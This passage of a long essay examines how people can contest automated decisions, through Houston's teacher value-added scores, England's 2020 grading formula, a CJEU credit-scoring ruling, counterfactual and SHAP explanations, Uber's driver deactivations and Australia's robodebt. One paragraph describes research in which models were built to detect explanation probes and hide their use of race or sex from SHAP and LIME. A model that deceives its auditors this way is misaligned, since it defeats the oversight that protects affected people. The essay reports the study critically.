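If a teacher did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. The district explained in a list of frequently asked questions that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. It would have to pay again, and every other teacher's score might change.

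The judge also concluded that if one teacher's score depends on the data about all the others, that teacher can't confirm the score is right without seeing their data. In many machine-learning systems, too, each record in the training data can influence the model's output for everyone, so correcting one record may mean retraining the model.

### What the court decided

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and several teachers sued in 2014. They relied on an old rule for public schools in that part of the United States, under which a school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error in the reason. The rule and the argument for inspection both rest on the idea that people can't contest what they can't examine.

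The closest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the men couldn't have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the laboratory had described its methods and the controllers had been able to question its director. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith agreed with the teachers that their position was the same.

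The district argued that the Constitution didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said the district still couldn't violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public body uses a secret method that is incompatible with due process, it should stop using that method for decisions about employees, and the company can keep its secret. The district also argued that teachers had no right to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. Smith replied that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

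The district's remaining defence was that the score was only one factor, an argument that had worked against Loomis. Smith didn't believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore a score that the district used to define ineffective teachers.

The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and won it on three of the four claims.

- Procedural due process: the teachers said they lacked the information to challenge a dismissal. Smith refused the district's request, so this claim could go to trial.
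- Substantive due process: they said the scores had no rational connection to the goal of effective teaching. The district won. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the law lets governments use a blunt tool.
- Vagueness: they said the system didn't tell them how to get a better rating. The district won, because teachers knew in general terms what EVAAS measured and that a low score could cost them their jobs.
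- Equal protection: they said the district made supervisors bring their ratings of classroom teaching into line with the scores. The district denied this but won in any case, because such a practice doesn't divide teachers into classes that the law can compare.

The allegation about classroom ratings failed as a legal claim, but it still matters. A teacher's best evidence against a bad score would be a good report from a supervisor, and the teacher would lose that evidence if the supervisor lowered the report to match the score.

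The court did not find that the scores were wrong or that value-added scoring is unlawful. Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. He allowed only the first to proceed, and he did not issue a final judgment on it.

The two sides settled in October 2017 without a trial. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, gives the terms. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they can't independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The settlement would still allow dismissals based on a score that teachers could check.

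The settlement was a slow correction, coming more than three years after the lawsuit and about six years after the first scores. In *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, Loewus (2017) reports that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The union's press release mentions no recalculated scores and no teachers who got their jobs back. At least a dozen union members whom the district had proposed to dismiss over low scores had resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any hearing.

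### Checking a score without publishing the method

Smith treated it as a choice between disclosing the method and giving up the policy. Computer scientists have proposed a middle option, which lets outsiders verify that an organisation followed its secret rule without seeing the rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They point out that even when an organisation publishes its code, a reader still can't tell whether it used that code in her case.

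Their proposal relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A company runs its program's text and a secret key through a public function, which produces a short string of characters that the company can print in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the program from the string. But if the company later reveals the program and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the string matches, which it won't if the company has changed even one line of the program.

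The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Kroll and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want the richer one to pay for lunch. With such a proof, they could find out who should pay without either learning how much money the other has.

In Houston the procedure could have gone like this:

1. Before the tests, SAS publishes a commitment to its program. Call it A.
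2. After the tests, it publishes a commitment B to all the pupils' records and a commitment C to the teachers' scores.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the program in A, applied to the records in B, gives the scores in C. Anyone can check the proof with suitable software.
4. If a teacher challenges her score, a court can order SAS to open the commitments to a judge or an expert, in private if necessary. They can see at once whether SAS has swapped the program or the data.

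This would prove that SAS used the same program for every teacher and finalized it before anyone knew the results. It would rule out the possibility that someone had altered a score by hand to get rid of a particular teacher. The district's teachers had no such assurance in 2012.

The teacher with the wrong pupil on her list would gain much less. The program would process the false record, and the proof would confirm an index of −2.1. To find the mistake, someone would have to open her pupils' part of B and compare it with the school's registers. SAS could commit to each record separately, so that she could check her own pupils without seeing anyone else's. But her score also depends on pupils across the state, so she would have to hope that other people had checked theirs.

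Smith defined a score as accurate if the calculation followed SAS's own method, used the right data, and ran on software that someone had properly tested and maintained. The proof would cover only the first condition. If the program contains a bug, the commitment preserves it. Kroll and colleagues also point out that proving someone followed a rule does not show that the rule is lawful or sensible.

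They also warn that designers have to build these tools in from the beginning. The district couldn't have added them in 2014 to verify scores from 2012. The calculations may also be too slow or expensive for some applications.

The law professor Pauline Kim raises a different objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), where she argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the cause of a bias often lies in society and not in the code. The Houston teachers, for example, complained that the scores disadvantaged those who taught pupils still learning English. Only a comparison of results across many teachers could answer that complaint, since SAS could score every teacher by the same rule and still put some at a disadvantage.

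Joshua Kroll, the proposal's lead author, has since put more weight on the people who choose a system. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that whoever controls a system chooses whether it is opaque, and should have to show why they judged it fit for its purpose. Houston would have done badly by that standard. It did not make access to the method a condition of the contract or pay an outside statistician to check a sample of scores under a confidentiality agreement, though either would have been much simpler than cryptography.

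### England's formula

England's exam grades of 2020 had almost the opposite problem. On 18 March the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Schools instead gave each student the grade they thought the student would have achieved, as Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) explain in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. Schools also ranked their students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

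The exams regulator, Ofqual, expected these grades to be generous, since earlier research had found that teachers tend to overpredict. It therefore designed a formula to adjust them. For most classes the formula ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) gives it in full. For each grade k and each school j,

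P = c + r × (q − p),

where

- P is the share of this year's students who should get grade k or higher,
- c is the share of the school's students who got grade k or higher in recent years,
- p is the share of those earlier students that one would have predicted from their previous exam results,
- q is the same prediction for this year's students,
- r is the proportion of students with previous results on file, taking this year's proportion or the earlier one, whichever is lower.

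The predictions p and q come from a national table. For A levels, the exams that most students take at 18, Ofqual divided students into ten groups by their average result in the GCSE exams at 16. It then worked out how often each group had achieved each grade in the subject. The term q − p therefore raises a school's grades if this year's students are stronger than earlier ones, and lowers them if they are weaker.

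In an invented example, an A-level class has ten students, and its school entered 30 students over the previous three years. Previous results exist for all 30 earlier students and for nine of this year's ten, so r is 0.9.

| | A or higher | B or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier students' results (c) | 20% | 50% |
| Prediction for earlier students (p) | 25% | 55% |
| Prediction for this year's students (q) | 35% | 65% |
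| Result of the formula (P) | 29% | 59% |
| Number of students, out of ten | 3 | 6 |
| Number according to their teachers | 5 | 8 |

The top three students in the ranking get an A or higher, and the next three get a B. The fourth and fifth students, whom the teachers had given an A, drop to a B, and the seventh and eighth lose their B. None of the four can argue that their work deserved better, because their work affects the calculation only through the ranking. Finally, Ofqual moved the grade boundaries nationwide to match a national prediction, which could still change the result for students close to a boundary.

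Very small classes got different treatment, because a few past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured size by

n = 1 ÷ (0.5/students this year + 0.5/students in earlier years).

If n was under 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was 15 or more, the formula decided the grades, and in between the two were blended. The class of ten has an n of 15, so the formula applies in full. A class of five with 15 earlier students has an n of 7.5, so the teachers' grades count for three-quarters. Ofqual knew that this favoured small classes if teachers were generous, but thought it would be worse to mark down students in large classes to compensate. Any group of schools with unusually small classes would have benefited.

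### What a reader of the formula could find

A patient reader could test Ofqual's method on paper, but no one in Houston could do the same with EVAAS. Readers can even catch slips in the report's worked example, which gives the share of earlier students with an A or higher as 19.1% in one step and 19.7% in another. Eight students in that class get an A or higher with either figure, but teachers could not have seen a similar slip inside SAS's software.

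The formula also has more serious weaknesses. For example, a school might have had no students achieve an A*, the top grade, in three years. Its students have always come from the fifth of Ofqual's ten groups, and so do nine of this year's ten, but the tenth comes from the top group. In the report's example table, 36.1% of students in the top group get an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth group. The prediction for the class rises from 0.5% to about 4.1%, so the formula awards an A* to 3.6% of the ten students, which is about a third of a person and rounds to zero.

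She would most likely have earned less than an A*, so the formula looks reasonable in her case. But among 100 students like her, each at a similar school, about 36 would probably have earned an A*, and at this stage the formula gives it to none of them. The final national adjustment could have raised some of them to an A*.

Ofqual had tested the method on the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding classes of fewer than ten. However, an error of one grade could matter a great deal to a student whose university place depended on it. Ofqual concluded that the method was about as accurate as normal marking, but this assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly. Ofqual also looked for unfairness between social groups and found only very small effects. These were averages, though, and the main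 objection was that a student's grade depended on how other students at the school had done.

### Why the grades were withdrawn

People had made that objection before results day. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released under freedom-of-information law, contains a warning, written before the results judging by its wording, of "a significant danger that inequality will be baked into the system", because students would be judged by their schools' past results. Another concern was that the approach would hurt schools that were improving.

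The formula supports the second point. If a school's share of A grades rose from 10% to 20% to 30% over three years, with classes of the same size, then c is the average, 20%. Unless this year's students have better previous results than those earlier classes, the school gets 20% A grades, even though its most recent class got 30%.

The writer could identify this problem without the formula because Ofqual had already announced that it would "draw on the historical outcomes" of each school. Ofqual kept the approach anyway.

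According to its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), Ofqual published the full method on 13 August 2020. Students received their A-level results the same day. Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades, according to news reports, and students protested in the streets. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead came on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

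The formula and the results came out on the same day, so the dates can't show which of them led to the grades being withdrawn. The results seem the more likely cause, because the main objection to the formula had been public for some time without changing anything, while on 13 August a very large number of students received lower grades than their teachers had given them. Few of them can have worked through a technical report of more than a hundred pages between that Thursday and the following Monday, and a student who got a B when her teachers had given her an A didn't need to read it to object.

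Publication probably still helped. Ofqual couldn't deny that grades depended on a school's past, and statisticians could explain to journalists how the rule for small classes worked. Without the report, the argument might have gone on longer, as it did over COMPAS. But the kind of proof Kroll and colleagues propose would have been useless, because critics objected to the formula itself and hardly anyone suspected Ofqual of failing to follow it.

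Houston's teachers could see their results too, and they waited about six years. Secrecy is only one possible explanation for the difference. The English students all got their grades on the same morning and needed university places within weeks, while Houston's teachers faced dismissal one at a time. The students also had a second assessment to compare with the official grade. A teacher with an index of −2.1 had no other figure to show that it should have been −1.9, and if supervisors really did adjust their ratings to fit the index, she had even less evidence against it.

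England's adjusted grades were easy to replace because schools had already submitted a grade for every student. Officials could reverse the whole adjustment with one decision. Houston had no other scores, so its only quick remedy was to stop using the ones it had.

England quickly reversed the lowered grades, but nobody checked which of them had been wrong, so the reversal wasn't quite a correction. If teachers were as generous as Ofqual expected, many students kept grades they wouldn't have earned in an exam. The formula's critics had no way to check the teachers' judgement either.

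## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the company had judged her, it sent her a score that showed very good credit. She therefore seems not to have seen the score behind the refusal, whereas Houston's teachers at least saw the scores their employer used, though they couldn't check them.

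Her complaint led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on what companies must tell people about automated decisions. The CJEU interprets EU law for national courts. The case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.
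- Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Dun & Bradstreet hadn't refused CK anything itself. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the CJEU had ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, the agency and the company using its score could each have left the explanation to the other.

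The score seems to have come from an ordinary formula that assigned values to facts such as date of birth, sex and address. Nothing in the judgment suggests that it came from machine learning.

### Five years after the first court order

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told CK was a trade secret. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. CK had learned only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her, which didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

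The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already given her enough information. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced, and in February 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court asked the CJEU what information the company had to give her. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first court had agreed with her. Its judgment didn't get her the phone contract, which would have cost €120 a year, or settle whether she was creditworthy. The Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over.

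The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false, because it indicated very good credit while the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite. CK could notice this only because the score she received contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score that it had never used, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

### What CK would need, and what she can demand

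The Vienna court had appointed an expert to list what CK would need. The CJEU didn't adopt the list. It ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

| What the expert said CK should get | What the CJEU's ruling gives her |
|---|---|
| Her own data behind each factor | Yes, and she must be able to check them |
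| The formula | Not necessarily, and a complex formula isn't an explanation on its own |
| The value she received for each factor | No specific right, but the company must explain how it got its result |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | No specific right, but a court may accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | No direct right; if other people's data are involved, an authority or court decides how much she may see |

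The CJEU said that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough of an explanation, because most people couldn't use it. Someone who receives forty pages of equations still may not know why the company refused her. The court added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, so a lender that chooses a model nobody can follow takes on a legal risk.

A formula is still better than a plain-language summary for finding an error, which was the test in the Houston case. But the CJEU mainly asked whether CK could understand the decision well enough to contest it.

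Austrian law went further than Dun & Bradstreet's argument by generally denying people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that no country may settle the matter in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and may order full or partial disclosure. Loomis would have been better off under this rule, because a judge could have seen the COMPAS formula even if Loomis couldn't.

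The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough to check that an explanation is true, pointing out that the right would be worthless if companies could send false information. The CJEU answered less directly, by requiring an explanation to describe the procedure the company "actually applied". A false explanation is therefore unlawful, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the score it disclosed differed from the one it used. But this doesn't give CK a way to detect a false explanation that fits the refusal. The list of comparable scores would help, since the same formula can't give different scores to two people with identical data.

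Regulators may ask for somewhat more than the CJEU did. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance that would require two explanations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. The general explanation, usually in a privacy statement, would cover the logic, the kinds of data and the weights of the factors. The personal explanation would be given on request.

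### A scorecard with one wrong entry

Suppose a phone operator scores applicants on four factors and accepts anyone with at least 65 points. One applicant's file looks like this.

| Factor | Points | Her file | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under €1,500: 5; €1,500–2,499: 15; €2,500 or more: 30 | €1,800 | 15 |
| Unpaid bills | None: 30; one: 10; more: 0 | One | 10 |
| Years at current address | Under 2: 5; 2 to 5: 15; over 5: 25 | 3 | 15 |
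| Existing loans | None or one: 20; more: 10 | One | 20 |
| Total | | | 60 |

The unpaid bill belongs to the previous tenant of her flat. Without it, she would have 80 points and a contract.

If the operator gives her the whole scorecard, she can find the wrong entry and prove that it changed the result. Rodríguez, the prisoner who found an error on his COMPAS form, could not prove that the error changed his result. She can also challenge the scoring rules. An applicant who earns €2,500 gets 15 points more than one who earns €2,499, and people who move often lose points even if they have always paid their bills.

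The operator might instead give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in her data that would have led to a different decision. It has at least three to choose from:

- with an income of €2,500, she would have had 75 points,
- with more than five years at her address, she would have had 70,
- with no unpaid bills, she would have had 80.

All three are true. She will spot the mistake at once if the operator picks the unpaid bill, but she may look for a better-paid job if it picks her income.

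Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who in 2018 proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions under the GDPR, gave a method for finding them. A program searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's score, y′ is the score she needs, d is a measure of how far the altered data are from hers, and λ sets how closely the new score must match the target. The choice of d matters a great deal. Someone has to decide whether another €700 a month is a bigger change than another three years at an address, and that person works for the operator.

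The CJEU said a court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. With this scorecard, that would work well if the operator covered every factor. She could compare the list with her file, see that the bill was false, and know that correcting it would get her accepted, without seeing the points. If the operator gave only one counterfactual and chose a different factor, she could still find the false bill in her copy of the data, but she wouldn't know whether it had affected the result.

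### Dividing the blame for a score

The operator could also use a feature attribution, which divides the responsibility for a score among the factors. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and which borrows from game theory. It starts from the average score of a reference group, puts in the applicant's own data one factor at a time, and records how much the score moves at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Factor i gets

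φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of factors already filled in, and v(S) is the average score when those factors take her values and the others vary as they do in the reference group. On a scorecard that only adds up points, the order makes no difference, and φᵢ is her points minus the group's average points for that factor.

The result depends on the reference group. Here are two reasonable choices.

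| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | SHAP value | Average, accepted with 65 to 75 points | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 24 | −9 | 17 | −2 |
| Unpaid bills | 10 | 16 | −6 | 24 | −14 |
| Address | 15 | 17 | −2 | 16 | −1 |
| Loans | 20 | 15 | +5 | 13 | +7 |
| Total | 60 | 72 | −12 | 70 | −10 |

Her main problem is her income when she is compared with all applicants, but the unpaid bill when she is compared with people the operator only just accepted. Both columns are correct, and they differ even though the scorecard is a very simple model. An operator that wanted to hide a weakness in its data on unpaid bills could choose the comparison with all applicants.

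Either column would at least show her that the bill had counted against her, so she could dispute it. But SHAP gives her neither the cut-off nor the points for a clean record, so she couldn't show that 60 should have been 80.

### American refusal notices

US lenders have faced this choice of reference group for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't just say that she missed the qualifying score.

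The official commentary on Regulation B allows several ways of picking the reasons for a score-based refusal. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. These methods match the two columns above almost exactly, so two lenders with the same scorecard could both obey the law and list different reasons first. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Since only three factors count against her in either column, a full notice would probably mention the unpaid bill.

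But a lender can write "length of residence" on the notice without adding that the period was too short, and it needn't give the points or the cut-off. If the lender used a credit bureau's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to the name of the bureau, the score, a free copy of her file and an investigation of any entry she disputes, usually within 30 days. Together, the notice and these rights work well for correcting a false entry but are much less useful for challenging a bad rule.

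The US notice is less detailed than a GDPR explanation, but it comes sooner and is required whether or not a machine decided alone. If US law had covered CK's contract, she would probably have received a list of reasons within weeks. She would have had no right to ask an American lender to explain the procedure it had applied to her.

### Explanations that don't match the model

Attributions for a simple scorecard disagree only because people choose different reference groups, but those for complex models also disagree because each method approximates the model differently. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets and six kinds of model. They measured, for example, how many of the most important factors two methods shared, and whether the methods agreed on which factors counted for or against a person. The methods often disagreed.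 When the researchers asked data scientists how they chose between conflicting explanations, many said they used rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, points out that if a simplified model built to explain a complex one agrees with it 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 would get an explanation that predicts a different decision from the one the lender made, and many more could get one that predicts the lender's decision but gives the wrong reason for it.

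A company can also mislead people deliberately. SHAP and a similar method called LIME test a model on altered versions of real cases, and many of these altered cases are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this using data about crime and credit. They built models that could distinguish real cases from altered ones, and that used race or sex to decide the real cases and a harmless factor to decide the altered ones. The explanations often ranked the harmless factor as most important, although it had played no part in any real decision.

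An auditor with access to the model could have caught this trick by changing the race or sex in real cases and running them again, but an applicant who has only the explanation can't do this. This matters legally because the CJEU said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found in 2026 that common explanation methods give weak grounds for a challenge, which suggests that a company could offer one of them and satisfy the wording of the ruling without serving its purpose.

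### Does explanation replace disclosure?

Wachter and her co-authors defended counterfactuals because people can use them without understanding the model. A good one should help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk sums up further practical advantages: engineers can get a counterfactual out of a complex model more easily than a full account, lay people can follow it, and it needn't reveal trade secrets.

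Counterfactuals are also easier to test than attributions. Anyone who can run the model can test the claim "With no unpaid bills, you would have been accepted" in a minute. The claim that the unpaid bill accounts for 14 points of her shortfall has no similar test, because the figure depends on which group she was compared with.

Pamuk doubts that counterfactuals empower people as much as their defenders think. People who receive one can only act on it or ignore it. They can't tell whether the procedure behind it is reliable, so they take it on authority, and whoever selects the counterfactual gains influence over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses software to tell parents what to do to keep their child. The parents might have to move house or start treatment without seeing why it would help, and they could hardly refuse.

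Pamuk is writing about governments. A customer who is refused a phone contract can try another operator, so the objection is weaker in CK's case unless the other operators buy their scores from the same agency. The objection still applies to the woman with the previous tenant's bill if the operator only tells her to earn more.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object to explanations more generally. They contrast disclosure, where outsiders see the actual documents or data, with communication, where the organisation tells outsiders about material it keeps hidden. The organisation then chooses what to include, and no outsider checks whether the account is accurate. They fear that once an explanation counts as transparency, companies will have a better excuse for keeping everything else secret.

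CK's experience closely matches this fear. Dun & Bradstreet chose what to send her, and the information it sent seems to have been untrue. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets partly answers the objection, since a judge may see the original material, but someone has to doubt the explanation before that can happen.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. Busuioc and colleagues accept that raw material is harder to read, but they expect journalists, lawyers and academics to read it for everyone else. Pamuk thinks this would give too much power to technical experts who answer to nobody, and would rather have governments justify a whole system in public, by standards that voters can argue about. That would have suited the English students, whose complaint was about the formula, but it wouldn't help find a previous tenant's unpaid bill, which only the person concerned is likely to recognise.

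### Uber's automatic deactivations

CK could complain to the courts, but Article 22 is supposed to give people a quicker remedy by guaranteeing that a human can reconsider a machine's decision. Its largest test so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it had cut off drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

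According to the authority, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. It suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as a driver taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The authority found that no one had assessed these cases before the drivers lost their income, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made the decisions. The findings don't depend on whether the software was AI. A company that used a fixed minimum rating to cut off a driver's income, without anyone looking at the case, would break the law in the same way.

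The drivers needed outside help to contest this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection authority, says that the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 of them. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

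Uber calls the new fine disproportionate and has appealed. It told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That small number may support Uber's argument about the size of the fine, but it weakens any excuse for not reviewing the cases, because one employee spending an hour on each could have reviewed all 126 in just over three weeks.

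The two sides disagree about whether a person looked at each permanent deactivation, which good records should settle. A log of who reviewed a case, what they saw and what they decided would let a court check Uber's claim. Without one, the court would have to choose between the company's word and the regulator's findings.

According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says it stopped the automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. If so, it corrected the practice within about two years of the complaint, and the penalty came four years later. The fine doesn't repay any driver's lost income, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The fine may also be overturned. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts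 have annulled, or companies are still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

### When a human review counts

A decision is still automated if an employee merely approves whatever the software proposes. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that, in the Dutch authority's view, a human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and that Uber's process did not meet this standard.

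The authority had published guidance on such reviews in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use. For a driver flagged over a detour, that might mean asking whether the police had closed a road. A reviewer who sees only the map and the fraud warning is working from the same evidence the software used, and will probably reach the same conclusion.

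A reviewer, like a driver, may be unable to understand an opaque system. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations responding to the authority's consultation described certain algorithms as virtually impossible for reviewers to follow. A reviewer who can't follow the algorithm can't judge whether its fraud warning was sound. But if she has the time and authority to hear the driver, she can still overturn the warning because of the closed road.

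These standards may soon matter less, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The UK loosened its own version earlier that year, though Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that companies there must still tell people about automated decisions and offer a human review.

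Under the present law, a driver whose case gets a careful human review could have a weaker claim to know how the software flagged him than a driver the software cut off by itself. The GDPR guarantees an explanation of the logic only for decisions that Article 22 covers, and Article 22 no longer applies once a person contributes meaningfully to the decision. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that doesn't require full automation, but it covers only some systems.

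## Welfare checks in Australia and Amsterdam

The Dutch authority fined Uber for letting software suspend drivers before anyone had looked at their cases. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government treated hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients similarly. Its robodebt scheme compared the income they had reported with tax records, and automatically demanded money that many of them didn't owe. The scheme used ordinary software, not AI, and its worst fault was a division that anyone could have checked with a calculator.

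### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits who work part-time or casually have to report their income every fortnight, because it can reduce that fortnight's payment. The tax office has only the totals that employers report, which may cover a whole year. According to Justice Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the Robodebt scheme divided each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's true income in each one.

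In an invented example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 in a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned. A student has the same employer all year but works in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, and claims no benefit for those. In the other 13 she earns nothing and receives the full benefit.

| | What happened | What the scheme assumed |
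|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight of work | A$1,600 | A$800 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$800 |
| Income for the year | A$20,800 | A$20,800 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight she claimed | A$600 | A$275 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The benefit for an income of A$800 is 600 − 0.5 × (800 − 150) = A$275, so she appears to have been overpaid 13 times, by A$325 each time. The scheme also treated overpayments as the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings her bill to A$4,647.50, although she owes nothing.

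Someone who really earned A$800 every fortnight, and hid it while drawing the full benefit for half the year, would have the same annual total and would owe the A$4,225. The annual total doesn't show when the money came in, so better arithmetic can't tell the two people apart. According to an analysis for the later public inquiry, which Austaxpolicy summarises, students were especially likely to suffer from this because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

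Officials rarely used averaging before robodebt, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady income. A compliance officer would review the most suspicious files and often ask the employer for details. Robodebt dropped that review and left recipients to disprove the averaged figure. Robodebt went back as far as the financial year 2010–11, so some recipients needed payslips about six years old. If a recipient didn't reply, the government could send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

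An internal government analysis in 2014 had already found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Who could see the rule

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme, and their files contained most of what a critic would have needed. In December 2014 in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the draft proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way the government calculated overpayments would not change.

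The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice in 2017. Officials first held back the 2014 advice. They later sent it with new advice that contradicted it, and falsely claimed to have adjusted the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report, published that April, gave substantial weight to a department head's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited the report as evidence that it was.

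Although the rule was simple enough for a school pupil to follow, it was opaque to ministers and to the official whose job was to investigate it. Recipients saw the income figure that the government had used, but the inquiry found the process at times "impenetrable" to them. Secrecy and poor communication caused this opacity.

### Hundreds of decisions that nobody published

Recipients could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set it aside. The tribunal's first tier heard welfare cases in private, normally without a representative from the department, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could ask for a second hearing, and the tribunal usually published the results of those hearings.

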